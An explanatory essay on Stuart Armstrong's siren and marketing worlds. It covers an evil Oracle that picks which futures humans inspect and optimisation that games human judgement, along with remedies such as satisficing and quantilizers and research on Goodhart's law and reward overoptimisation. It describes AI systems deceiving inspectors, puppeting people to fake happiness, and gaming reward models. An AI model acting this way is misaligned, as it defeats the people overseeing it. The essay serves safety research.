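# Siren worlds and marketing worlds: the danger of choosing the future that looks best

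## The argument: why the best-looking future may be a bad one

Siren worlds and marketing worlds are hypothetical futures that look excellent to anyone who inspects them but may be terrible. Both ideas come from *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, which Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted in April 2014 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and the risks of advanced AI. Armstrong thinks it would be very dangerous to search through all possible futures and choose the one that looked best to us. He attributes the danger to the thoroughness of the search, so a smaller or less thorough search would be safer.

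Some schemes for controlling a powerful AI, or for giving it goals, involve roughly this kind of search. One of them, Paul Christiano's "indirect normativity", prompted the post.

### An Oracle that follows the rules

An Oracle, as LessWrong's *Oracle AI* defines it, is a superintelligent system that only answers questions and has no ability to act in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name. In Armstrong's story we ask an Oracle to design future worlds for us. Each design comes with a list of steps that would bring it about. We inspect the design, and if we approve, the steps go ahead and that world becomes real, exactly as drawn. (He assumes away accidents in the execution.)

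This Oracle is evil. It wants the future to go badly and has hidden this from us. But our controls make it carry out the whole procedure honestly, so it cannot show us one world and build another. It can only choose which worlds we see.

Whether that is enough for it to do serious harm depends on how good we are at looking. Armstrong uses the term "inspection criteria" for everything we would use to judge a proposed world, including our values and preferences, the ways we would explore the world, the follow-up questions we would ask, the measures and summaries we would rely on, and any clever tricks we might invent for finding out what was really going on. Spot checks are therefore already part of the criteria, so proposing them does not reveal a gap in the argument.

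However clever the criteria are, they are far simpler than a universe, so much of any proposed world will go unexamined or be too complicated for a human mind to follow. The Oracle therefore has a well-defined problem: design a world that passes inspection but is otherwise as bad as possible. The result is called a siren world, and in a large universe it can contain a great deal of misery. The one exception Armstrong allows is perfect criteria, which would make the Oracle fail. But if we had those, we would already have solved the problem of saying what is valuable and would hardly need the Oracle's designs.

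A siren world would be full of flashing colours if flashing colours could hack a human brain. Armstrong's example is subtler, and he thought that he and many of his readers would fall for it. The world at first looks complicated and wrong, even frightening, but hints at something more underneath. As the viewer investigates, patterns appear that seem to explain both the world and what goodness is. They confirm ideas about a worthwhile life that the viewer had only half formed or did not know about. Whenever the viewer has a doubt, looking further turns it into more confirmation. The viewer could keep looking for years, feeling wiser all the time, and never find the suffering, because it is hidden at a level of complexity that no human will ever reach.

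The idea that a good future may be frightening at first appeared earlier on the same forum, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary*. The essay describes utopias as reassuring and dull, whereas a eutopia, a future that really is very good, would be scary. *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary* summarises the reasoning: a visitor from the past would find parts of our own world horrifying, and some of those parts are improvements. The same summary warns that most scary things are not eutopian. Still, someone who accepts the essay's argument will count a certain kind of strangeness in a world's favour. Strangeness then becomes one more inspection criterion that a siren world can easily meet.

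### Taking the Oracle away

The evil Oracle is there to make it plausible that siren worlds are possible. Once we grant that, Armstrong says, we can drop the Oracle. A world that would fool us is among the possible worlds whether or not anyone designs it, just as a library of all possible books would contain the most persuasive swindle even if no swindler wrote it. A search through every possible world will eventually reach it, and if we then stop to inspect it, we will be fooled just as if the Oracle had designed it.

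*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, makes the same point more generally: a large and sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies, even if no adversary put them there.

Several commenters on the post found this too abstract. One pointed out that nobody has the computing power to simulate whole universes, and could not see how to be seduced by "a siren that can't sing to me". Armstrong agreed that Christiano's write-up had this problem, but said we may also face a more modest situation, in which we ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result, and say yes or no. Another commenter observed that a blind search would never find a siren world, or even a very good one, because there are too many worlds to search. The likelier mistake is to build an AI that works out which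 world we would rate highest and then shows us that one. Such an AI would not be aiming to hide anything. It would put far too much effort into making the world look good, and might make it bad in ways we don't see because the appearance required it.

Armstrong replied that this is a marketing world, not a siren world. Siren worlds, he wrote, "are optimised to be bad and hide this fact". A marketing world results from optimising for looks alone, and anything bad about it is a side effect. According to him, even a neutral Oracle would give us a marketing world if it simply maximised our score.

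### Why marketing worlds come out on top

The argument depends mostly on marketing worlds, because the case for worrying about siren worlds alone is rather weak. Armstrong points out that a full search will also find eutopias that look wonderful, and there may well be many more of them than siren worlds. Being happy is presumably easier than being miserable while flawlessly faking happiness, since a siren world needs a vast apparatus to conceal its horrors. So somebody who picked from the very top of the ranking might have decent odds of getting a eutopia rather than a siren world.

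Marketing worlds also rank near the top, because the ranking measures apparent value (how highly a world scores on inspection) rather than true value (how good it is). All the effort in a marketing world goes into its score, whereas in a eutopia it goes into people's lives. Happy people do not announce their happiness in case someone is watching from outside, and if everything they did proclaimed it, we would have reason to doubt it. Armstrong compares this to the old worry about AI that the most reliable way to demonstrate maximal happiness is to wire people's mouths into smiles.

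A commenter objected that the best-looking outcome might simply be good. Armstrong answered with a contest between two superintelligences, each in charge of a world. The first has a population of free, happy people whom it does not push around. The second has human-like puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything, and it controls them so skilfully that no human observer can detect the control. An observer scores both worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know about. Armstrong asked which of them can get the higher score.

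The puppeteer's world must look at least as good to the observer as the world of free people. Puppets can show the observer anything free people might, as well as things free people never would. Free people have bad moods and quarrel, and some will be rude about institutions the observer values. The superintelligence that leaves its people free has accepted a limit on what it may do with them, and that limit cannot improve the best impression its world could make.

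The commenter then raised a fair question about where persuasion ends and control begins. People might understand that their existence depends on looking attractive to the observer, and freely decide to put on a display while living as they please where the observer never looks. Armstrong replied that he did not need a sharp line. An AI that refuses to sacrifice its people's happiness or sense of meaning for the score is still at a disadvantage against one that will talk them into whatever behaviour the score requires. That seems right, but it shows only that the winner will be the AI that cares least about anything but the score. How bad the winner's world would be is a separate and contested question.

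### Goodhart's law, with our own judgement as the measure

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The best-known version comes from Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) retells the usual illustration, in which planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made, so it made enormous numbers of tiny, useless ones.

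Armstrong called his argument an "epistemic" version of this law, meaning one about knowledge. The measure here is our whole ability to tell whether a world is good, rather than a factory's count of nails. If we came across a happy-looking world by accident, its appearance would be decent evidence that the people in it were happy. But it would be very weak evidence if we had picked that world for looking the happiest of all possible worlds, because it would look happy whether or not its people were.

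Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms, and *Embedded Agency* separates four of them, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- In the regressional kind, the measure is just a noisy guide. Pick basketball players by height alone and they will on average play less well than their height led you to expect.
- In the extremal kind, strong selection takes you outside the range where measure and goal went together.
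- In the causal kind, the measure never produced the goal to begin with, as when someone carries an umbrella in order to make it rain.
- In the adversarial kind, other agents manipulate the measure on purpose.

One later commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the evil Oracle is an adversarial case, and that the worlds without a builder are regressional or extremal ones. Marketing worlds seem to fit the extremal kind best. We learned how looks relate to reality from ordinary places and people, and the top scorer among all possible worlds is nothing like them. *Embedded Agency* points out that the breakdown in this relationship may not show at all under weak optimisation. A trial run with a small search could therefore find no problems and still give us no evidence about a large one.

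Armstrong argues that adding safeguards changes which world comes top, but that it still comes top for the same sort of reason. Suppose a program summarises each world and rejects the ones with bad summaries, a deeper automated check tests the survivors, and only then does a person look briefly at the winner. The search will now find whatever world is best at passing the summary, passing the check and appealing to the person. The Soviet planners ran into the same problem when they responded to the tiny nails by rewarding total weight instead. Within a few years the factory was making heavy lumps of steel.

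Wentworth arrived at much the same picture eight years later, without an Oracle or a search through universes. He imagined people labelling plans or outcomes as good or bad, and an AI trained to produce the ones labelled good. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. Mild optimization pressure produces something like Instagram food, a burger or milkshake built to be photographed but awkward to eat and mediocre in taste. Enormous pressure produces what he called a "Potemkin village world", one "designed to look amazing, but with nothing behind the facade". As in the puppet comparison, this world might contain no living humans, he added, because even happy people sometimes do things that put the labellers off.

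### What has to be true for the argument to work

Armstrong's argument assumes that the range of options is so large that it includes worlds made only to look good, that the inspection criteria differ from what we really value, that the search is strong enough to reach the extremes, and that the top-scoring world is chosen. Under these assumptions, he concludes that the winner will be a marketing world or possibly a siren world. He expects that a world picked at random from those we would call good enough would probably turn out well, so he is not claiming that most good-looking worlds are bad.

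Wentworth argues that the assumption of imperfect criteria is not a law of nature, though people treat it as one more often than they do the other assumptions. His example is an electronic device that might leak secrets by radio. If its designers ensure only that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever eavesdropper can still extract information using more elaborate statistics. If they ensure that the two have zero mutual information, a stricter mathematical condition, the eavesdropper can learn nothing from the leak. Some measures, then, remain reliable under unlimited optimization pressure. But this one is available only because information theory defines exactly what the designers wanted. Nobody has an exact definition of a good future, so Armstrong's assumption looks safe for now.

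One commenter doubted that a siren world with a cast of convincing zombies was any simpler to specify than a truly friendly superintelligence, which would make siren worlds scarce among possible futures. Armstrong agreed that they are scarce but said this made no difference: "they are only a threat because they score so high".

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model for checking this. An AI controls two switches at a railway junction, and each switch either sends one train straight on or makes it turn. If both trains turn, they crash. The AI scores three of the four combinations of switch settings exactly as people do and gets the other one wrong.

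| Setting | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One way they model optimisation is to multiply the starting probability of each setting by e^(k × score), where k is the AI's optimising power, and then rescale so the probabilities add up to one. If all four settings start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, about 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50.

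One bad setting in four is not rare, so imagine a bigger railway with a million settings, where a single crash scores 1.0 and all the others score 0.9. At k = 0 the crash has a one-in-a-million chance. Its odds grow exponentially with k, and by about k = 138 it is as likely as all the other settings combined. Making the crash a thousand times rarer divides its odds by a fixed number, which only moves that point to about k = 207. A search that always takes the top scorer corresponds to infinite k, so it would choose the crash however rare it was.

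Cross and colleagues prove a general version for any finite set of states. If people value some states more than others and regard none as perfect, an error in scoring a single state can be catastrophic, meaning that human value falls to its lowest possible level as optimising power grows. This happens when the worst state is given a perfect score and the other scores are left unchanged. Perfect states offer a little protection, because a catastrophic scoring must then lower the score of every perfect state as well as raise that of the worst.

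The theorem shows that such a scoring can pass a test that tolerates even one error, but not that training is likely to produce it. A random error would probably be harmless. The errors behind siren worlds are not random in this way, since a siren world is by definition a terrible state that our inspection scores very highly.

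## Searching less: satisficing, limited search and random choice among good options

Armstrong's own remedy, proposed in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, is to keep our inspection criteria but choose at random among the acceptable worlds instead of taking the one with the highest score. A world is acceptable if we would look at it and judge it pretty cool, or even really great. He trusts a random pick because siren and marketing worlds have to meet very specific conditions, so worlds that are simply acceptable far outnumber them.

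Satisficing means taking an option that is good enough instead of the one that scores highest. It suits this problem because a flawed measure can work well as a threshold even when it fails as a target to maximize. If the choice is made at random among the worlds that pass the threshold, a siren world's enormous score makes it no more likely to be chosen than a decent world that barely passes.

Nobody could list every acceptable world and draw one at random, though, so a practical method would have to get the same effect by searching only part of the space.

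### How many worlds to look at

One option is to take a random sample of worlds and pick the best. Armstrong thought that a sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain no siren or marketing world, but no good world either. Finding good ones would probably take a sample of at least a trillion. As the sample grows, its best world improves, but the sample also becomes more likely to include a world made to fool us.

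In the comments he gave an example with much larger, invented numbers. In it, one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, and he suggested searching 10^101 or 10^102 worlds.

| Worlds sampled | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected | The best of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (a trillion) | 10^-88 | 10^-108 | Almost surely not even acceptable |
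| 10^102 | 100 | 10^-18 | Almost surely acceptable |
| 10^119 | 10^19 | 0.1 | Bad about 10% of the time |
| 10^121 | 10^21 | 10 | Almost surely bad |

A sample of between 10^101 and 10^117 worlds would almost surely include an acceptable one, with at most a one in a thousand chance of including a bad one. With a sample size near the middle of that range, either frequency could be misjudged by a factor of a million and the sample would still very probably include an acceptable world and no bad one. This margin depends on the assumption that acceptable worlds are 10^20 times as common as bad ones. If one world in 10^101 were bad, a sample of 10^101 would contain ten acceptable worlds and one bad one on average, and the bad one would score highest.

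A commenter called Lumifer suggested going through the worlds and stopping at the first acceptable one. Armstrong added this to his post and called it better than his own version. With the same figures, about one in 10^20 of the worlds that pass inspection is bad. If the worlds come up in random order, the first to pass is a random draw from all such worlds, so it has the same chance of being bad. This gives Armstrong the random choice he wanted without the impossible list. Taking the best of 10^102 worlds is a hundred times riskier.

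Another commenter objected that a smaller search can't improve the odds, since it cuts the expected number of siren worlds and of acceptable worlds in the same proportion. This is correct if we take the first world that passes. But Armstrong had been assuming that we take the world with the highest score. In that case the size of the search matters a great deal, because a single siren world is enough to outscore every acceptable one.

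On Armstrong's assumptions, raising the pass mark also makes a horrific result more likely, which one commenter found counter-intuitive. If we raise it until only one honest world in 10^119 passes, while the siren and marketing worlds still pass easily, one in eleven of the worlds that pass will be bad.

Another commenter compared the search to pressing a button that gives you money but has a one in five million chance of killing you each time. In the search, each press makes an AI simulate another future, and you may stop at any time and bring about the best one so far. Once a siren world comes up, you will be unable to resist it. The commenter concluded that the best policy is probably to press a limited number of times, without constraining what kind of world may appear. Armstrong replied that he counted this as a constrained search too.

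### Twenty-five decisions

Nearly all the worlds that a random search examines are worthless. Armstrong therefore also considered restricting the search to futures we could realistically bring about. Suppose we have 25 yes-or-no decisions to make, such as which stocks to buy, which charities to support, or which of 25 very different AIs to switch on. These decisions can be combined in 2^25 ways, giving about 33.5 million possible futures.

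He thought that so few worlds were unlikely to include a marketing world. He also thought they were far more likely to include an acceptable one than 33 million random worlds, because they depend on decisions that we believe are important. We could then choose the world with the highest score.

The "absolutely crucial proviso" is that none of the AIs is itself trying to score well on our inspection criteria. If one of them is, switching it on leads to a marketing world, which will rank first among 33 million options as easily as among a trillion. Limiting the number of options protects us only against bad worlds that turn up by chance.

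A later commenter gave an example in which the proviso fails. One of the decisions is whether to buy stock in a small AI company. Some years later the company builds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI is more likely to exist if the company gets our money, so it has a reason to make its world look good to an inspector, which would take little effort. Nobody would have spotted this AI among the original 25 options.

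The same commenter described a case in which merely looking at a forecast is dangerous. The inspector looks at a predicted image of a random spot on the Earth's surface and sees a billboard with a very persuasive argument for building the paperclip AI, along with instructions, which the inspector follows. This could happen even if the forecast was meant to inform a decision as trivial as which shoe to lace first. None of Armstrong's remedies helps here, because they are all rules for choosing after we have looked. The example requires a forecast accurate enough to reproduce the text on the billboard, so a cruder forecast would be safer.

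### Quantilizers

All these proposals depend on bad options being rare. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how much protection this rarity can give. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, the quantilizer, as a formal version of satisficing.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that we have some reason to trust. This distribution gives each option a probability, such as how likely a human is to take that action. The quantilizer ranks the options by expected utility (its estimate of how well each will score), keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to their base probabilities. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

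Discarding the rest of the distribution and rescaling multiplies the probability of each surviving option by at most 1/q. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

With q = 0.1 the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This holds for every such harm, including those nobody thought to put into the score. According to MIRI, quantilizing is also the best strategy that guarantees this limit. A strategy that made some option more than 1/q times as likely as in the base would exceed the limit if all the harm lay in that option.

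Suppose there are a million equally likely plans, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The top-scoring plan is a disaster with a hidden harm of one million, and the others have no hidden harm.

| Way of choosing | Average score | Chance of disaster | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Top scorer | 1.0 | Certain | 1,000,000 |

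The quantilizer scores half a percent below the maximum and makes the disaster ten thousand times less likely than under full optimisation.

A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* points out that drawing N options from the base distribution and taking the best is simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. Each option is then at most N times as likely to be chosen as under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most N times as high. The same reasoning applies to Armstrong's limited sample, where 10^102 draws, each with a 10^-120 chance of being bad, give a 10^-18 risk that at least one is bad.

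*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested a quantilizing agent in a small simulated grid. One, two or four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and another tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. An agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method for maximising reward, went for the fake tile. In the reported case, its average apparent reward was 0.923 and its average true reward was 0.0085. The quantilizing agent got a similar apparent reward and a much higher true one, though its results varied much more. A threshold of 0.8 leaves only the goal tiles and the fake one, so a random choice among them is right half the time with one goal tile and four times out of five with four.

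### What the bound does not promise

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution. If 5% of the base options are disasters, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose a disaster every time without breaking the bound. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe. But it also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Accepting more risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the example with a million plans, lowering q from 0.01 to one in a million raises the average score by only 0.005 and makes the disaster certain.

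Treating all possible plans as equally likely would be a poor choice of base distribution. If the goal is to produce a huge number of diamonds, for example, there may be no cut-off above which most plans would produce real ones. Plans that pass a high threshold may tend to work by building a powerful AI with aims of its own, in which case satisficing fails for the same reason. A base made of human actions is easier to trust because we have seen how such actions turn out, but it limits what the quantilizer can achieve. With q = 0.001, a brilliant plan that a human would think of once in a million tries has at most a one in a thousand chance of being chosen.

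MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, because the factors of 1/q multiply. Suppose a quantilizer writes a computer program one character at a time, each time choosing from the top half of the distribution. No single character becomes more than twice as likely, but a particular 40-character program can become 2^40 times as likely, which is about a trillion. Quantilizers are also weak when ordinary actions in the base distribution already tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Even typical human behaviour may then carry a large expected harm, which the quantilizer can multiply by up to 1/q.

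The most damaging objection in the 2014 thread is that bad worlds may not be rare. A commenter suggested that an attempt to build a friendly AI is more likely to go slightly wrong than to succeed. Worlds run by these flawed AIs might look like siren or marketing worlds, and be just as bad. Armstrong answered only that this was an interesting thought. If such worlds were nine times as common as the good worlds that pass inspection, then choosing at random among the worlds that pass would go wrong 90% of the time, and so would taking the first one, regardless of the size of the search.

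An evil Oracle defeats satisficing differently, by deciding which worlds we see. Armstrong granted that we would then be in just as much trouble as if we were maximising, and "probably more trouble, in fact". He didn't explain why it might be worse, but a low threshold gives the Oracle more worlds to choose from, so it can look for the worst of them. His remedy is meant for searches where nobody has tampered with the order of the options.

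One commenter disliked all these fixes because they amount to "doing the wrong thing less effectively", but admitted to having no better one. The description is fair, but I don't think it is a strong objection, because searching less effectively protects against disasters when they are rare. In the railway with a million settings, a weak search almost never causes the crash, even though its score is faulty.

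### When a satisficer builds a maximiser

So far the satisficer has been a procedure for choosing a world. A satisficing AI that goes on acting raises a further problem, which Armstrong described in October 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer aims for an expected nine paperclips. It stops once it is 90% sure it has built ten, and doesn't go on to turn the universe into paperclips or recount the existing ones over and over. But nothing in this goal rules out building a maximiser, which is often a very good way to reach a target.

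*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* distinguishes two weaknesses. A satisficer can design a successor that isn't a satisficer, and in some situations it will prefer to become a maximiser itself. The paper also describes a "doubly-bounded satisficer" that does not turn into a maximiser, at least not directly, but adds that this design isn't directly useful for anything. The wiki entry *soft optimizer* points out that a satisficer can approve of other ways of thinking as well as its own. We therefore can't count on it to stay mild unless it does all its thinking with fixed methods that are known not to maximise, and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

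MIRI's answer is that maximising may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer is unlikely to hand the job to a maximiser if doing so is very improbable under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* notes, however, that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points seem right. The bound covers building a maximiser as it does any other harmful action, but how much it protects depends on the base distribution. Programmers often write optimising software, so building a maximiser might not be unusual for a quantilizer that imitated AI researchers.

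### Satisficing in current AI systems

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, by Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, presented a satisficing method for language models called SITAlign in July 2025. It works while a model is producing its answer, so it needs no retraining. It maximises one main objective and requires the others to stay above set thresholds. This is only partly satisficing in Armstrong's sense, because SITAlign still maximises the main objective and so can still exploit any flaw in how that objective is measured.

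Progress on full quantilizers has been slower. The LessWrong page *Quantilization* calls them more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion published by Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AIs said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The alternative proposed there is an AI that values each further gain less than the one before. Unlike a quantilizer, such an AI can still be an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

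Training from human feedback already includes something similar to a base distribution. The comment on *explained simply quantilizers* notes that developers commonly penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. But this penalty is weaker than Taylor's cap. Making a one-in-a-million output certain adds only about 14 (the natural logarithm of a million) to the KL divergence, so a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could never make that output more likely than one in 10,000, however high it scored.

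## Is the best-looking world worse than an ordinary good one?

Armstrong's advice to pick at random among acceptable worlds makes sense only if the top-scoring world is likely to be worse than the others. A commenter in the 2014 thread argued that he had not shown this. The world with the highest apparent value almost certainly isn't the one with the highest true value, but that doesn't mean its true value is low. Our inspection criteria are our best estimate of what is good, so the commenter thought that even a marketing world would be our best bet.

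The same commenter described a simple model that fits Armstrong's stated assumptions but not his conclusion. In this model, apparent and true value are uncorrelated among the acceptable worlds, so the best-looking world may be bad, but on average it is exactly as good as a random acceptable world.

A related objection is that good things tend to come together. A car can't be very fast and use little fuel without being aerodynamic, so anyone who selects cars for speed and fuel economy will also get aerodynamic ones. Perhaps a world that does superbly on everything we can inspect must also have many of the good qualities we can't inspect.

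Armstrong replied that resources are finite, so maximizing apparent value will probably use up effort and energy that could have gone into true value. If we want apples but score worlds by how many bananas they contain, the highest-scoring world is "likely to contain no apples at all".

### A hundred units to spend

To see when this reply holds, suppose a world has 100 units of resources to divide between a good that inspectors can see and one that they can't. The visible good gets a units and the hidden good gets the remaining b. Inspectors score the world by a alone and accept it if a is at least 50. The top-scoring world has a = 100. In a random acceptable world, a is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100.

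| True value | Top scorer | Random acceptable world, on average |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 100 | 100 |
| a + b/2 | 100 | 87.5 |
| a + 2b | 100 | 125 |
| √a + √b | 10 | 13.3 |
| The smaller of a and b | 0 | 25 |

The top scorer is worse than an ordinary good world only when the units taken from the unseen good were worth more than what they add to the seen one. Finite resources alone don't guarantee this, since nothing is lost in the first row and the top scorer is the better choice in the second. Diminishing returns make it likely, because a hard search ends by taking the last few units of the unseen good and adding them to an already large stock of the seen one.

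Another commenter doubted that a lower score would lead to more of the unseen good, since nothing directs the spare resources towards it. But in the square-root case, the random world is still better on average if just 9% of the units not used for the seen good go to the unseen one. A world drawn at random from all possible worlds may not reach even that share. It is more plausible in worlds that people might actually bring about, because people work for things they value whether or not an inspector would notice them.

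The example also fixes the total at 100 units, whereas a search through all possible worlds would favour richer ones. Under the square-root formula, a world with 200 units, all spent on the seen good, is worth 14.1, the same as a world with the best possible split of 100. But in the last row, no amount of wealth helps, because a world with none of the unseen good is worth nothing.

Armstrong later separated the two claims in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. One claim, that maximising a substitute for true value does less good than maximising true value directly, is a tautology. The other, that true value eventually falls, is false for some goals, where true value rises instead. For example, if someone cares about average welfare but maximises the welfare of the worst-off person, the average may rise faster than the welfare being maximised. Anyone who expects a fall must therefore be relying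 on some special fact about human values.

### Overestimates and valleys

Picking the highest-scoring option leads to disappointment even when the errors are just random noise, because the top scorer among many is likely to have too high a score. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose true values and errors are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 options will score about 4.6 but be worth about 2.3. The best-scoring of a million will score about 6.9 but be worth about 3.4. The overestimate grows, but so does the true value, so considering more options is still worthwhile.

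This is the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that it is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but that options above a high cut-off still have a higher true value on average. On its own, this effect supports the commenter rather than Armstrong.

Marketing worlds belong to the extremal kind, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide in two. In the first, the rule we learned is too simple, and the terms it leaves out become important at the extremes. In the second, the relationship between goal and measure changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In their simple model of this change, the gap between goal and measure switches from one constant to another, and the new gap could help or hurt us. So calling marketing worlds extremal doesn't show that they are bad.

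The commenter's objection fails for siren worlds because they are adversarial. In one of the models in the same paper, an agent who knows what measure a regulator will use favours cases where a large error in that measure coincides with the agent's own goal. When the regulator selects for high scores, it also selects for what the agent wants. An evil Oracle does the same with worlds, deliberately giving the world that looks best a low true value.

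### When the score leaves something out

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem similar to the bananas argument. They describe a world by a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. Increasing any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources. The score counts only some of the features and rises with each of those. Then the world with the highest score has every uncounted feature at its lowest level.

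Suppose the highest-scoring world has some uncounted feature above its minimum. Reducing that feature slightly would save resources without changing the score, and using those resources on a counted feature would raise the score. This contradicts the assumption that the world already had the highest score.

The car objection applies to the proof's assumption about trade-offs. Making a car less aerodynamic frees up nothing that could make it faster, so the trade in the proof isn't available. How far this protects us depends on the searcher's abilities. For ordinary people, the easiest way to fill a town with cheerful inhabitants may be to make them happy, but the superintelligence with puppets can produce the cheerfulness without the happiness.

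The theorem also doesn't establish whether the winning world is worse than the one we started with. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, the score is x alone, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The score is highest at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where true value is also about 4.25. Maximizing the score therefore lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 3 of each good, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for someone who starts with 2 of each. True value has no diminishing returns here, but each extra unit of happiness uses up more of the limit of 20 than the last, which has the same effect.

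Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did prove that optimisation can become arbitrarily harmful, under a further mathematical condition. Neth objects that the harm follows only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and that the condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level. He proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** every truly best world has more than the minimum of at least one uncounted feature. The top-scoring world is then not a truly best one.
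- **Actual Balance:** some uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and any world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. Maximising the score then eventually leaves us worse off than we are now.

Minimal Balance implies two different peaks, which the commenter had already granted. Actual Balance implies the valley but comes close to assuming it, since it includes the claim that losing the feature would outweigh any gain elsewhere. That claim is easy to accept if the feature is whether anybody is conscious, but much harder if it is the quality of the poetry. Armstrong's argument is therefore strongest when inspection misses something that nothing else can replace.

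### Rare worlds with enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as true value plus an independent error. The average true value of very high-scoring options then depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If they become rare fast enough (a light tail) and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options above a cut-off grows without limit as the cut-off rises. But if enormous errors are common enough compared with enormous true values (a heavy tail), that average falls back to the average of all the options.

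As a rough illustration, suppose true values average 0 and almost never exceed 4, but one world in a thousand has an error of +100 in its score. Practically every world that scores above 50 has the error. Scoring above 50 is therefore no evidence of a high true value, and such worlds are worth 0 on average.

This is nearly the commenter's model of uncorrelated values, and the top scorer comes out average, not terrible. An average result is fine if the search covers only acceptable worlds, but nearly all possible worlds are worthless. Searching through all of them with heavy-tailed errors could therefore lead to a world far worse than an ordinary good one, even if nobody aims for harm.

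Kwa and colleagues note that choosing by a cut-off could also describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options. With heavy-tailed errors, satisficing with a very high cut-off fails in the same way as maximising. They also show that heavy tails can make the KL penalty used in training language models ineffective. A model can give a tiny probability to outputs with extremely high scores, which raises its average score as far as you like while the penalty stays close to zero. Its true performance may be no better than before training.

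To find out which kind of tail occurs in practice, they examined reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a text. They scored 30,000 random strings with each of two models, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with one of them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but the favourable theorems require the error to be independent of true value, and the paper says that real errors probably aren't.

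The highest-scoring options can also be worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal.

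Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that the strong version is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complicated, so the error can grow in many directions that the training objective doesn't restrict. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the tail of the error or work out in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. Maier et al. therefore want a limit on optimisation. Being unable to locate the danger point is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the point is near.

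A comment on Armstrong's post *All I know is Goodhart* shows how such a point can stay hidden. True value is x + 2y, but the optimiser's score counts only x. At first x is 2 and y is 10, so true value is 22. Raising x to 10 brings true value to 30. But x and y draw on a shared pool of 20 units, which is now used up, so each further unit of x takes one from y. When x reaches 20, y is 0 and true value is 20, lower than at the start. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when true value begins to fall.

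### How often true value falls in experiments

Researchers can measure the effect directly when they choose the true goal themselves. In an experiment first released in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold standard" scoring model in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models on its scores, then optimised a language model to score well on those reward models. The gold-standard score rose and then fell, according to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024). The fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data.

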